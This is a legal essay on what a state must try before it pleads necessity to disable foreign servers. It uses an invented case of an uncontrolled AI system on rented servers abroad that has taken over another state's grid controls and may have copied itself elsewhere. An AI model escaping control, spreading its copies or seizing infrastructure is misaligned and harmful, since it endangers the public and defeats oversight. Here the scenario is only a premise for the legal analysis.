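# The "only way" requirement: what a state must try before disabling foreign servers that run a dangerous AI system

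## When a state needs to plead necessity for disabling servers abroad

Under international law, a state that has broken an obligation to another state can avoid responsibility by pleading necessity. It must show that the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The standard wording is in Article 25 of the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law. The Commission's official explanation of each article is called the Commentary. The articles are not a treaty, but in 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted the main conditions in an earlier draft of Article 25 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

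The plea matters for AI because a dangerous system may run on servers in another country. Suppose an AI system is running outside anyone's control on 300 rented servers in state B, owned by a provider based in state C. The system has gained access to the controls of state A's electricity grid, and A's engineers expect a blackout in 36 hours. A can disable the servers remotely, but B has done nothing wrong. May A disable them?

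The case is invented, and there is very little law specifically on AI emergencies. Most of the authority comes from the general rules on state responsibility and from writing about human hackers. *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (Lahmann, 2023) starts from a similar invented case, in which malware is raising the pressure in a Norwegian gas pipeline. Technicians think the pipe may burst within hours, and Norway could destroy the controlling server, which is near Moscow and whose owner nobody can identify. Governments are also preparing for real operations of this kind. On 1 October 2026, Japan began a policy of "active cyber defence" that lets its police and Self-Defence Forces enter attacking servers and neutralise them before any damage occurs (テレ朝NEWS, *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置*, 2026).

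### Whether the operation breaks the law at all

Under Article 2 of the International Law Commission's articles, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The operation would be attributable to A because A's own officials would carry it out, but a breach is harder to establish. If A owes B no obligation that the operation breaches, A has committed no wrongful act and needs no defence. Article 25 would then not require A to show that it had first tried to act through the provider, B's government or any other means.

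The obligation most obviously at stake is respect for B's territorial sovereignty. In its official position on cyber operations, the Government of Japan cites the Island of Palmas arbitration, in which the tribunal described sovereignty as a state's right to perform state functions on its own territory and to keep other states from doing so. If A sent agents into B to unplug the servers, they would plainly infringe that right. It would still be B's right even though the provider is based in C, because the servers are in B. Governments disagree about how far the rule applies when A's agents disable the servers remotely.

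*The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts their positions into three groups. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access to computer infrastructure on another state's territory is a violation, whatever its effects. On that view, A breaks the law as soon as it gets into the servers, before it switches anything off.

Japan and most Western states accept sovereignty as a binding rule but look for some harmful effect before finding a breach. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 restatement of the law on cyber operations by an international group of experts, takes the same approach. The effect can be physical damage, loss of functionality, or interference with inherently governmental functions. Stopping 300 servers from working looks like a loss of functionality, and Lahmann treats shutting down infrastructure abroad as a breach on its face. But Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021),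 in *The Plea of Necessity*, regard the threshold as unsettled except where there is damage, injury or a permanent loss of functionality. A could therefore argue that a shutdown of a few hours, which the provider can reverse, falls below it.

The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty has become a separate rule in cyberspace. It relies instead on the prohibition of intervention, which bars a state from coercing another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. A would not obviously be forcing any decision on B by switching off some rented machines. The United States has not committed itself to either view. According to Kurosaki, the United States said only, in its 2021 statement, that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances".

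If A shared the British view, it could say that it had breached nothing. Relying on that alone would be risky, because B would judge the operation by B's understanding of the law, and a court would apply its own. Although Japan belongs to the middle group, *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価* (山口, 2025), a paper for Japan's defence research institute, accepts that states with a broad view of sovereignty might judge the new Japanese operations to be violations. It then considers whether countermeasures or necessity could justify them.

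Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the French and African position, partly because governments now treat AI models and training data as national security assets and so want legal protection against intrusions that cause no visible damage. He grants that a majority of states cannot create custom simply by voting for it. Many states have also not yet published their own view. *사이버 공간에서의 국제법 적용에 관한 한국 정부 입장의 현재와 미래* (신, 2025) counted 33 states and two regional organisations that had done so by July 2025. Even if Kurosaki's forecast is wrong, a lasting shutdown of 300 servers would probably be unlawful under the middle position too. A careful adviser would therefore prepare to argue in the alternative that A broke no obligation and that, if it did, necessity excuses the breach.

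### The conditions of Article 25

Under Article 25, a state may not plead necessity "unless" it meets certain conditions. The International Law Commission chose this negative wording to mark the plea as exceptional and to discourage abuse. The state must meet all the conditions, and it is not the sole judge of whether it has done so.

- A must be protecting an essential interest. The Commission left the term open, but the Dutch government has given the electricity grid as an example, as Arimatsu and Schmitt note, so A should have little trouble here.
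- A grave and imminent peril must threaten that interest. A needs objective grounds for this and not just a fear of what might happen, though some uncertainty about the future is acceptable if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. Thirty-six hours is certainly close; how grave the blackout is depends on how many people lose power and for how long.
- Disabling the servers must be the only way to safeguard the interest. Under the Commentary, the plea fails if A had some other lawful means, even a costlier or less convenient one.
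- The operation must not seriously impair an essential interest of B, of any other state to which A owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. Arimatsu and Schmitt read this as a hard limit: if B's essential interests would suffer seriously, A cannot rescue its plea by proving that its own loss would have been far worse.
- The obligation that A breaks must not itself rule out necessity. Some treaties on armed conflict do so expressly, and others do so by implication, because the states that made them meant them to apply in emergencies.
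- A must not have contributed substantially to the situation. The Tallinn experts thought that a mere failure to protect one's own systems does not count as a contribution, while Lahmann sees no good reason to leave such neglect out of account.

Governments have increasingly accepted that the plea can apply to cyber operations. Lahmann lists France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The Czech Republic followed in 2024, according to the national positions collected in *Plea of necessity*, a reference page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. These states mostly accept the plea in general terms, though Sweden added that it would "only rarely" be available, which echoes the Commission. In 1998, while the Commission was still drafting, the United Kingdom objected that the plea would be open to very serious abuse.

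### What each defence requires of the host state

A might turn to such a demanding plea because necessity does not depend on anything that B, the injured state, has done beforehand. International law has other grounds on which a state may do what would otherwise be unlawful, and three come up regularly in discussions of cyber operations: consent, countermeasures and self-defence. As the International Law Commission explains in the Commentary, all three depend on B's prior conduct.

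The simplest case is consent. If B validly agrees to the operation, A does not wrong B as long as it keeps to the terms of the agreement. B has not agreed in the example, although whether A should have asked falls under the only-way requirement.

Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that an injured state takes to press a wrongdoing state to comply with its obligations. They must be roughly proportionate to the injury, and a state can take them only in response to a wrongful act attributable to another state. B has committed no such act, so A cannot take countermeasures against it.

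That could change if B did nothing after learning of the danger. Many governments hold that a state has a duty of due diligence to take feasible steps to end cyber operations from its territory that seriously harm other states. Germany and Japan accept that the duty applies in cyberspace, and Israel denies it. If the duty exists, and B knew about the AI system and could stop it but chose not to, A could argue that B had breached the duty and that A could take countermeasures. Arimatsu and Schmitt consider the case where the host state can do nothing to end the operation. That state breaches no duty, so the injured state cannot take countermeasures against it, however bad the harm.

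If a fourth state had deliberately released the AI system, A could take countermeasures against that state, but this would not justify disabling the servers in B. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* points out that the law of countermeasures does not permit a state to infringe the rights of a third state that is not responsible for the wrong. It gives the example of a state that responds to a malicious cyber operation by shutting down foreign infrastructure on which a whole region's communications depend. The shutdown may be lawful against the wrongdoer but still breach obligations to other states.

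Self-defence, under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, allows a state to use force in response to an armed attack. A would struggle to rely on it. The International Court of Justice has reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, and it is unclear whether a cyber operation that destroys nothing and injures nobody can qualify. In 2021 Arimatsu and Schmitt could find only France openly saying that it can, and they found no state that had yet relied on self-defence in answering a hostile cyber operation. States also disagree about whether self-defence covers attacks by groups with no state behind them. Many governments took the view that it does after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the Court has since shown discomfort with the idea.

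A claim of self-defence would also have to justify acting on B's territory. The United States and some other states claim a right to act in self-defence against non-state attackers on the territory of a state that is "unwilling or unable" to deal with them. Other governments dispute the doctrine, and nothing in the example suggests that B is unwilling or unable to act. Japan does not base its policy on self-defence. Its law allows the authorities to neutralise hostile servers when there has been no armed attack on Japan, as The Record reported, so 山口 looks for the legal basis in countermeasures and necessity.

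An uncontrolled AI system makes these gaps wider. Attributing private actors' conduct to a state normally requires showing that they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. This is often hard to prove in time when the attackers are human hackers. When nobody controls the system, there may be no such link to prove, and possibly no attacker in the legal sense. Necessity suits such cases better because it depends on the danger, regardless of who caused it. Arimatsu and Schmitt make that point about non-state groups and operations of unknown origin. Applying it to AI is an analogy, but a close one. It is also consistent with Norway's official position, quoted by Lahmann, which covers perils "whether cyber in nature or not".

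Norway also gives an example very close to A's case: a state disrupts a hostile operation that is using infrastructure in a third country, even though this violates the third country's sovereignty. But the general statement of the plea is safer for A to cite, because Norway describes the hostile operation as "internationally wrongful", and an AI system acting for no state may not fit that description.

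A can therefore plead necessity even if the host state, B, is innocent and the blackout has not yet happened, whereas a state may take countermeasures only against a wrong that has already occurred. Article 25 is strict because A is asking B to bear an intrusion for A's benefit, though B has done nothing to forfeit its rights.

### The limit on the use of force

The International Law Commission did not intend Article 25 to cover conduct that other rules of international law already regulate, and the Commentary singles out the rules on the use of force. Those rules have their own exceptions, chiefly self-defence and authorisation by the United Nations Security Council. A state that does not qualify for them cannot expect to justify its use of force by pleading necessity instead. Under Article 26, no defence in this part of the articles excuses the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which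 states may never depart, such as the prohibition of aggression.

The best-known precedent for destroying private property in a country at peace is the *Caroline* incident of 1837. British forces entered the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American-owned vessel that was carrying recruits and supplies to insurgents in Canada. Lawyers usually cite the incident as an example of self-defence. The Commission thought it really concerned necessity, but added that the law on the use of force had quite a different basis then. State A could cite it for the general idea that urgent danger may excuse an intrusion into an innocent state's territory, but not for a right to use force there today.

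Arimatsu and Schmitt report that the Tallinn experts disagreed about whether the exclusion is absolute. Some held that only self-defence or the Security Council can justify force. Others would also allow necessity to justify it in limited circumstances, since a state might otherwise have no way to respond to an operation that falls short of an armed attack or that nobody can attribute to a state. The Commentary supports the first view. France also appears to favour it, having stated in 2019 that measures taken out of necessity "remain peaceful" (statement reproduced by CCDCOE).

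A's plea of necessity depends a good deal on how it disables the servers. A cyber operation can count as a use of force without physical damage, for instance if it permanently stops a system from functioning. If A permanently disables the 300 servers, B can call the operation a use of force, and on the stricter view A then cannot plead necessity, however desperate its situation was. If A leaves the hardware intact and the provider can restart the servers later, A may still have violated B's sovereignty, but it has a much stronger argument that it did not use force and can therefore invoke Article 25.

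## What the words "only way" require

State A must show that disabling the 300 servers was "the only way for the State to safeguard an essential interest". In *Necessity in International Law*, Manton (2016) notes that "necessity" can mean anything from convenient to indispensable, and he places Article 25 at the indispensable end. He quotes James Crawford, who completed the articles as the International Law Commission's special rapporteur, as saying that "'only' means 'only'". Roberto Ago, the earlier rapporteur who designed the articles, put the requirement more strongly, saying that it had to be impossible to avert the peril by any other lawful means, even a "much more onerous" one.

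The Commission explained the requirement in paragraphs 15 and 16 of the Commentary on Article 25. Only a few sentences there concern alternatives, and each requires something different of A.

### Other lawful means

Under paragraph 15, A loses the plea if it has other means available that are "otherwise lawful", even if they are "more costly or less convenient". A therefore needs a list of everything that could keep the power on without breaching an obligation to another state. It might disconnect the grid's control systems from outside networks and send crews to run the substations by hand. It might ask the provider to switch off the machines, or ask B's government to order the provider to do so. If any of these would work, A cannot plead necessity, even if disabling the servers remotely would be much quicker and cheaper.

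Much depends on the word "available", which the Commission did not define. On Arimatsu and Schmitt's reading, an alternative is available despite high cost or inconvenience, unless these make it impossible to carry out. Running the substations by hand would therefore still be available to A if it were very expensive in overtime and lost output, but not if A had too few people who knew how to do it.

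Manton suggests that an alternative is not feasible if the burden it imposes would itself endanger an essential interest. For example, A could stop the AI system from causing a blackout by switching off the whole grid first, but that would cut off the electricity supply A is trying to protect. A short, planned outage in a few districts is harder to rule out, and B could argue that A had to accept that kind of inconvenience.

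The words "otherwise lawful" refer to international law. Under Ago's formula, other means are lawful if the state could have used them without breaching its international obligations. So A probably cannot discount an option just because its own statutes don't allow it. If A's ministers have no power to order a private grid operator to disconnect, but parliament could give them that power within a day, B would have a fair argument that the option was available.

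### Help from other states and organisations

The Commission added that a "way" may include cooperating with other states or acting through international organisations, as well as acting alone. One example is conservation measures taken by a regional fisheries agency.

That example resembles a 1990s dispute that the Commission also recounts. Canada believed that the Northwest Atlantic fisheries organisation's measures had failed to protect fish stocks, and its officials seized a Spanish fishing ship, the *Estai*, on the high seas. Spain replied that the seizure violated the convention under which the organisation worked. The International Court of Justice found that it had no jurisdiction, so it never decided whether Canada had run out of cooperative options.

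A would struggle to name an organisation with comparable powers over rented servers in B. Jakub Spáčil's *Plea of Necessity* (2022), an article on cyber operations that nobody can attribute to a state, lists some options, including referring the matter to the UN Security Council and using the European Union's joint diplomatic responses to cyber attacks. The Union has used those responses to impose travel bans and freeze assets, which would have no effect on an AI system that nobody controls. An organisation that cannot stop the system within 36 hours gives A no way to safeguard its grid, although B may still ask why A did not at least raise the alarm.

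Individual states are more likely to be able to help. Arimatsu and Schmitt conclude that if the host state is both willing and able to stop the threat, the threatened state cannot act there without the host's consent, even if the threatened state has better technology. They find the law less settled when the offer of help comes from a state with no duty to help. For example, if state D offers a tool that would lock the AI system out of A's grid, it is less clear whether A must accept it.

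The Tallinn Manual 2.0 records disagreement about whether A must accept D's offer. Most of its experts thought that A must, because the plea is unavailable as long as A has any feasible lawful alternative. A minority thought that A need only consider its own capabilities. Article 25's wording, the only way "for the State", could be read to support the minority, but their view is difficult to reconcile with what the Commission wrote about cooperation. A should assume that it must take up a workable offer from D. It would also be prudent for A to ask any state that obviously has such a tool, since B could argue that A would have received help if it had asked.

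### Limits on the operation itself

Even after A has run out of alternatives, the plea does not cover conduct that goes beyond what is "strictly necessary for the purpose" (end of paragraph 15). Suppose A's engineers find that only 40 of the 300 servers carry the connection to the grid's controls. If cutting off those 40 would prevent the blackout, A cannot rely on necessity for disabling the other 260, even if they run the same AI system and A wants it shut down.

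Arimatsu and Schmitt think the only-way requirement already implies that, if several unlawful operations have roughly the same chance of success, the state may use only the one that does the least harm to other states. Spáčil prefers to treat proportionality as a separate condition. In his view, the state must first establish that it has to intrude on the foreign servers, and then work out how to do so without causing more harm than necessary.

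A has to keep the operation narrow on either view, but the classification could affect what A is responsible for if it goes too far. If a needlessly wide operation was not the "only way", the whole plea might fail. If proportionality is a separate limit, A might be responsible only for the excess. The Commission's commentary on its 1980 draft, which Spáčil quotes, supports the milder result, because under it excessive conduct is wrongful even if necessity excuses the rest. Under the same passage, excused conduct becomes wrongful once the state continues it after the peril has passed.

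The operation must also have a good enough chance of working. An AI system is software, so it may have already copied itself to machines elsewhere, in which case A could disable all 300 servers and still suffer the blackout. Arimatsu and Schmitt find no agreed threshold for the likelihood of success. They think that requiring certainty would make the plea useless in technically complex emergencies, but that "some prospect" of success is too little to justify an intrusion on a state that may have had nothing to do with the threat. A should therefore at least look for copies before it acts.

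### Acting on incomplete evidence

A has to decide without knowing whether the provider could stop the servers, though this may be clear by the time anyone judges the plea. In paragraph 16, the Commission recognised that informed experts may disagree about the peril and about whether the state has any other means of averting it. In the same paragraph, it allowed for uncertainty about the future, but only if the available evidence clearly establishes the peril.

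Manton traces this rule to Crawford, who reasoned that a state cannot prove that a disaster would certainly have happened when its action is meant to prevent it. Crawford's version required evidence, such as a proper risk assessment, to "establish" the peril. The final Commentary uses "clearly established", and Manton thinks the extra word may contradict the allowance for scientific uncertainty. The Commission did not adopt a looser alternative that Crawford had also mentioned, under which it would be enough that the state could not reasonably exclude the peril on the best information available.

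A would therefore need more than a general worry that a capable AI system with access to the grid might do something terrible. Logs of the system's commands to substations would be much better evidence, as would a simulation showing that those commands would cut the power. A need not calculate the full damage before invoking necessity, as Germany and the Czech Republic both accept in the statements reproduced by CCDCOE.

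However, paragraph 16 may help A less than it seems. The Commission mentioned disagreement about the means but allowed only for uncertainty about the peril. It did not say what happens if a state reasonably but wrongly believes it has no alternative.

Arimatsu and Schmitt would ask what a reasonable state would have done in the same or similar circumstances. Manton argues for a stricter test, because the other state is usually innocent and should not have to bear the consequences of the acting state's mistake. He would let a tribunal use evidence that emerged later and require the acting state to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it had no other way.

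Suppose A's officials call the provider's emergency number for ten hours, get no answer and disable the servers. It later turns out that another of the provider's offices was open and could have shut the servers down in minutes. A could still meet the "only way" requirement under Arimatsu and Schmitt's test if a reasonable state would not have found that office, but it would probably fail under Manton's. Since the Commentary does not settle which test applies, A should search as if it will be judged with hindsight.

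### The softer test for distress

The Commission used a softer phrase in Article 24, on distress. This defence covers an official who breaks an international obligation because there is "no other reasonable way" of saving his or her own life, or the lives of people in his or her care. The typical case is a pilot who lands a damaged aircraft in a foreign country without permission. The Commission explained that the phrase gives the official some flexibility in choosing what to do, while keeping the defence exceptional. The test is still objective, so a sincere belief that there was no other way is not enough.

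The Commission probably left the word "reasonable" out of Article 25 deliberately, since it had used the word in Article 24. It did not compare the two phrases, but it did compare the articles' conditions for a state that has contributed to its own emergency, and said that Article 25 has the more categorical wording "because necessity needs to be more narrowly confined". The same reasoning probably explains "only way". Under Article 24, a pilot with a failing engine need not try for a distant airport at home just because the aircraft might reach it. Article 25 is stricter, so a government facing a blackout must take a lawful option that would work, even if it is so burdensome that a reasonable official would rather not.

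Treating a pilot and a government differently makes some sense, because a pilot may have minutes to decide and nobody to consult, while a government has specialists, allies and usually more time. The contrast is weaker if A discovers the threat an hour before the blackout, but Article 25 has no separate test for very short emergencies.

Reasonableness still has a role in necessity. The Commission refers to evidence "reasonably available", and Arimatsu and Schmitt refer to a reasonable state. But they use the idea mainly to judge what a state could have known and how it weighed the chances of success. A state must still use an alternative that it knows would work, even if that alternative is costly. Some lawyers would change the test to one of "reasonable means", which would make the two defences more similar.

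A could not avoid the stricter test by pleading distress. Distress requires a special relationship between the official who acts and the people in danger. A's cyber officers have no such relationship with the hospital patients across the country whom a blackout could kill. According to the Commission, general emergencies of this sort are more a matter of necessity.

Even a state pleading distress may have to seek consent first. In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration of 1990, France relied on distress to justify removing two officers from the island of Hao, where an agreement with New Zealand required them to stay. The tribunal said that France had to show it had tried in good faith to obtain New Zealand's consent. That agreement was specific to the two countries, so the ruling does not directly bind A. But necessity is a narrower defence than distress, so it would be odd if a state pleading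 necessity could skip this step.

### How governments have restated the test

CCDCOE quotes eight national positions on necessity in cyberspace. Six of them include the only-way requirement, either by stating it or by referring to Article 25.

| State | Year | Wording on alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2019 | "no other way to respond to this threat"; later, "no other real possibility of taking action" |
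| France | 2019 | No express condition |
| Germany | 2021 | Quotes "the only way" from Article 25 |
| Japan | 2021 | Refers to the requirements of Article 25 |
| Norway | 2021 | "the only way a State can safeguard" the interest |
| Switzerland | 2021 | "the only way for it to safeguard its essential interests" |
| Sweden | 2022 | "certain strict conditions", without listing this one |
| Czech Republic | 2024 | "the only way"; then "no other real possibility" |

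Japan's short statement may matter most in practice. Its government has accepted all the requirements of Article 25, so if it pleads necessity for an operation under the policy that began in October 2026, it will have to show that it had no lawful alternative.

France and Sweden do not mention alternatives, but neither rejects the requirement. Sweden refers to strict conditions, which presumably include this one. France says only that it "does not rule out" invoking distress or necessity. It adds that its response to an unlawful cyber attack is a discretionary political decision, but this concerns whether France chooses to act, not what the law allows. A could not safely cite either statement as support for a weaker test.

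The Dutch and Czech governments probably used the phrase "no other real possibility" to exclude options that exist only on paper, such as a request to a provider that has no means of stopping the servers in time. On that reading, "real" means much the same as "available" in the Commentary, and A would still have to use a lawful option that was expensive but workable. A's lawyers could argue for a softer requirement, under which an option is not "real" when it is so expensive or disruptive that no government would choose it. But both governments use the phrase alongside stricter wording. The Czech government first adopts the only-way requirement and then explains that necessity applies in exceptional cases, "namely" where there is no other real possibility. The Dutch government lists "no other way" among its conditions before using the looser phrase.

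Taken literally, the Dutch wording could even be harder to satisfy than Article 25. Article 25 requires that the act be the only way to *safeguard* the interest, while the Dutch text requires that the state have no other way to *respond* to the threat. A diplomatic protest is a response, although it would not save the grid. The Dutch government can hardly have intended the option of a futile protest to defeat the plea, so A should rely on the wording of Article 25.

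The Czech statement is the most recent of the eight. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* describes a newer position paper that uses the word "necessity" to support a different defence, countermeasures. The position paper argues that anonymity in cyberspace puts injured states at a disadvantage, which may show "the necessity of countermeasures". A could not use that argument to relax the only-way requirement, because countermeasures are available only against a state that has committed a wrong.

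### The Tallinn Manual's version

Rule 26 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies the plea of necessity to cyber operations. A state may act in response to acts that gravely and imminently threaten an essential interest when doing so is "the sole means of safeguarding it". "Sole means" appears to be the same test as "only way". Arimatsu and Schmitt draw on the Manual when they say that cost and inconvenience do not excuse a state from using a lawful alternative. Schmitt was the Manual's general editor, so their agreement with it is not independent confirmation.

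The rule's reference to "acts" could cause A a similar problem to Norway's example, because B might argue that an AI system outside anyone's control does not commit acts in the legal sense. A would again do better to cite Article 25.

In *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, the German lawyer Christian Schaller criticises Rule 26 for looking more permissive than the law it restates. Article 25 is worded as a prohibition with exceptions, while Rule 26 says that a state "may act" when it meets the conditions. The rule's text also leaves out two of Article 25's conditions, on other states' essential interests and on the acting state's own contribution to the emergency. Schaller acknowledges that the Manual's commentary restores both, so he finds no substantial discrepancy with Article 25. But an official who reads only the rule could think the law allows more than it does.

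He also doubts that the Manual's detailed account of necessity simply describes existing law, as its authors claimed. Writing in 2017, he knew of no case in which a state had invoked necessity in response to a cyber incident, so he looked to older disputes about ships, debts and fisheries. He thought these supported the three elements in Rule 26's text, including "sole means". He was less sure they supported the ban on seriously impairing other states' essential interests, which many writers had simply taken from Article 25.

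Schaller worries most about the Manual's test for imminence, under which a peril is imminent once the last opportunity to prevent it is about to pass. That opportunity may pass long before the harm occurs, so the test makes it easier for a state to claim that it had to act early. He warns that such a state will have to give thorough evidence that early action was the only way. If A's engineers had found the AI system three weeks before the expected blackout and learned that it was about to become much harder to disable, the Manual's test might allow A to call the peril imminent. A would still have to explain why three weeks were not enough to secure its own grid or to get help from the provider or B's government.

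## How courts and tribunals have applied the requirement

The leading decisions on the only-way requirement concern dams, customs duties, a security barrier and gas supplies, and none concerns a cyber operation. State A's lawyers would still have to start with them, because they show that judges are usually sceptical when a government claims it had no alternative. Lahmann observes that most pleas of necessity have failed on this condition, and that courts have read it so strictly that a state can hardly ever satisfy it.

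### Hungary's dams on the Danube

The International Court of Justice gave specific reasons when it applied the requirement in the 1997 *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary suspended its work at Nagymaros and upstream in the Gabčíkovo sector, and later abandoned it. It argued that the project endangered Budapest's drinking water and the groundwater, plants and wildlife of the floodplain.

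At Nagymaros, Hungary feared that the river would erode its bed below the dam and threaten Budapest's water supply. The Court replied that Hungary could have regularly discharged gravel into the river below the dam and, if necessary, treated river water to make it drinkable. Treatment would clearly have cost more, but the Court said this was "not determinative".

In the Gabčíkovo sector, the Court noted that the Dunakiliti dam stood on Hungarian territory, where Hungary could have built the works needed to regulate the flow along the old riverbed and its side channels. The treaty also allowed either country to take more water than the joint plan gave it, in return for a smaller share of the electricity. The two governments were already negotiating, and the talks might have changed the project and extended its deadlines.

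The Court required little proof that these alternatives would have worked. Hungary had to prove that stopping work was "the only possible response", but Slovakia, which had taken Czechoslovakia's place in the case, did not have to prove that gravel would have saved the riverbed. Both sides accepted that Hungary could have treated the water, but the Court said only that Hungary "seemed to be in a position" to control the flows "at least partially". Both governments had filed extensive scientific evidence, and the Court found it unnecessary to decide whose was better.

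The Court's approach could help B. Disconnecting the grid's control systems resembles the works at Dunakiliti because A could do it at home without anyone's permission. If that approach applied here, B would not have to prove that disconnection would certainly have kept the power on.

But the more basic weakness in Hungary's case was that the Court did not think the danger was established or imminent. A committee of Hungary's own Academy of Sciences had written in June 1989 that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were finished. The Court discussed gravel and water treatment only after "even supposing" that the dam would have created serious risks. It therefore never had to decide whether a state facing certain and immediate harm loses its plea because a measure that might only partly work was available. If A can prove that a blackout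 is 36 hours away, it can fairly distinguish its case from Hungary's.

### Pleas that courts rejected in a sentence

Other courts have said much less about this requirement. The *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* case, decided by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, began with a tanker that sold fuel to three fishing vessels in October 1997, about 22 nautical miles from a Guinean island, according to the Tribunal's summary (ITLOS, 1999). Guinea seized the tanker under customs laws that it had extended into its exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea where a coastal state has rights mainly over fish and other resources.

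The peril Guinea claimed was a loss of tax revenue. In the passage Lahmann quotes, the Tribunal held that, however essential this revenue was, "it cannot be suggested" that extending the customs laws was the only means of protecting it. The Tribunal did not say what Guinea should have done instead. Presumably Guinea could have raised the money from the fishing companies another way.

The International Court of Justice addressed the requirement briefly in its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory. Israel said the wall was meant to stop attacks on its population. The Court was "not convinced" that building it "along the route chosen" was the only means of protecting Israel against the peril it had invoked. The passage appears in the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012),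 a collection of decisions that refer to the International Law Commission's articles.

The Court did not name an alternative here either, but its reference to the route shows that it asked whether Israel needed this particular barrier in this place, rather than a barrier of some kind. Similarly, A would have to defend the particular operation that it carried out against the particular servers. It could not succeed just by showing that it had to do something about the AI system, or even that it had to use cyber means.

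In 1991 an arbitral tribunal considered measures Burundi had taken against the rights of a Libyan shareholder in a joint company. It simply stated that the measures did not appear to have been the only means of protecting an essential interest.

The tribunal in *(DS)2 v. Madagascar* (2020) may have given the shortest answer of all. The investors' textile factory had burned down, and their company was trying to collect the insurance money. *De Sutter and others v. Madagascar (II)*, a case summary by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reports that the attorney-general intervened in the local court case, which allegedly halted enforcement against the insurer. On the plea of necessity, the tribunal considered whether police inaction could have been the only way to deal with the situation. In the translation Lahmann quotes, it was "sufficient to articulate the hypothesis" to see that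 the idea had no basis. The tribunal did not need to show that police action would have succeeded, because the state was trying to justify having done nothing. A committee upheld the award in 2022.

Most of these pleas were weak on their face. A tribunal that thinks a government obviously had other ways of collecting tax has little reason to list them. The opinion on the wall is harder to explain this way, because the danger of attacks was real. It suggests that a court can reject the plea in one sentence, even when the state has a serious security problem, if the state does not submit detailed evidence about its alternatives.

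### Three tribunals on the same Argentine crisis

Most of the case law on necessity comes from claims by foreign investors. Many of these go to ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, which sets up a separate tribunal for each case. Argentina has been the most prominent defendant, but Egypt, Zimbabwe and Ukraine have also pleaded necessity against investors, according to *Investment tribunals the duty of compensation in cases of necessity*. A tribunal rejected Ukraine's plea in an unpublished award.

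Argentina privatised its gas industry in the early 1990s, when it had fixed the peso at one US dollar. Investors understood that the gas companies could calculate their tariffs in dollars and raise them every six months in line with American producer prices. During the economic crisis of 1998 to 2002, Argentina suspended these increases and then ended the link to the dollar. Several American investors claimed compensation under a 1991 treaty between the two countries, and Argentina argued that it had acted out of necessity.

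The tribunal in *CMS Gas Transmission Company v. The Argentine Republic* (ICSID, 2005) accepted that Argentina's economic crisis was severe and that the government had reason to act to prevent collapse. It also acknowledged that the question of alternatives was "indeed debatable", since distinguished economists disagreed. Some supported what Argentina had done, while others suggested replacing the peso with the dollar or paying subsidies directly to the affected people and industries.

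The tribunal thought its task was only to establish whether Argentina had had one way to respond or several, so it refused to say which policy would have been better. Citing the Commentary's rule on costlier alternatives, it concluded that Argentina's measures "were not the only steps available". It apparently thought it enough that serious people had proposed subsidies or dollarisation, and it did not find that either would have stopped the collapse.

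The tribunal in *Sempra v. Argentina* (2007) went further. It reasoned that history shows "there are always many approaches" to resolving economic crises, so it was hard to believe that Argentina had only one. Taken literally, this reasoning would defeat any plea of necessity based on an economic crisis, whatever the evidence. The award is also weaker authority because a committee annulled it in 2010 for failing to apply the emergency clause in the investment treaty. Another committee annulled the award in *Enron*, a related case, partly because that tribunal had not explained what it took "only way" to mean.

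Between those two awards, the tribunal in *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006) reached the opposite result on the same crisis. It excused Argentina's breaches from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003, but held Argentina responsible for those outside that period. It accepted that Argentina could have drafted its recovery plan in several ways, but found that the country needed an economy-wide response that had to deal with utility tariffs.

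The tribunals disagreed partly about how severe the crisis was, but they also defined the act differently. It is easy to think of alternatives to a freeze on gas tariffs, but the only alternative to an economic rescue plan is to have no plan. A might also define its act broadly, as "containing the AI system", with the operation against the servers in B as one part of it. B would answer that Article 25 refers to an act "not in conformity with an international obligation", and that the only such act was the intrusion on its territory. B's argument is stronger, because otherwise a state could satisfy the requirement just by describing its conduct in general enough terms.

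*LG&E* is also a weak precedent for A because it rested mainly on the investment treaty, which permitted measures "necessary" to maintain public order or protect essential security interests. The tribunal used Article 25 to support its reading of that clause and said that its Article 25 analysis alone did not establish Argentina's defence, according to extracts collected by the United Nations. Nothing in the running example suggests that A and B have a treaty with such a clause.

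### Egypt's gas and the risk of blackouts

The facts closest to A's are in the ICSID case *Unión Fenosa Gas, S.A. v. Arab Republic of Egypt* (2018), because Egypt said it was trying to prevent blackouts. A Spanish company had a contract for natural gas to supply its export plant at Damietta, on the Egyptian coast. Egypt cut the supply almost to nothing, arguing that it needed the gas for its own electricity and that blackouts after the 2011 revolution might lead to violence.

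The company said Egypt could instead have reserved the promised gas, bought gas abroad, or shared the shortage proportionately among all users. At a minimum, it said, Egypt could have paid the company's costs of finding replacement gas.

The tribunal focused on how Egypt had divided its available gas. In 2012 and 2013, power stations and another export plant each received 14% less than they needed, and industrial users 12% less. Damietta received 60% less, and the company lost 96% of the volumes it had contracted to export. The tribunal reasoned that if cutting off Damietta had been the only way to protect the country, Egypt would have had to cut other commercial users just as deeply, which it had not done.

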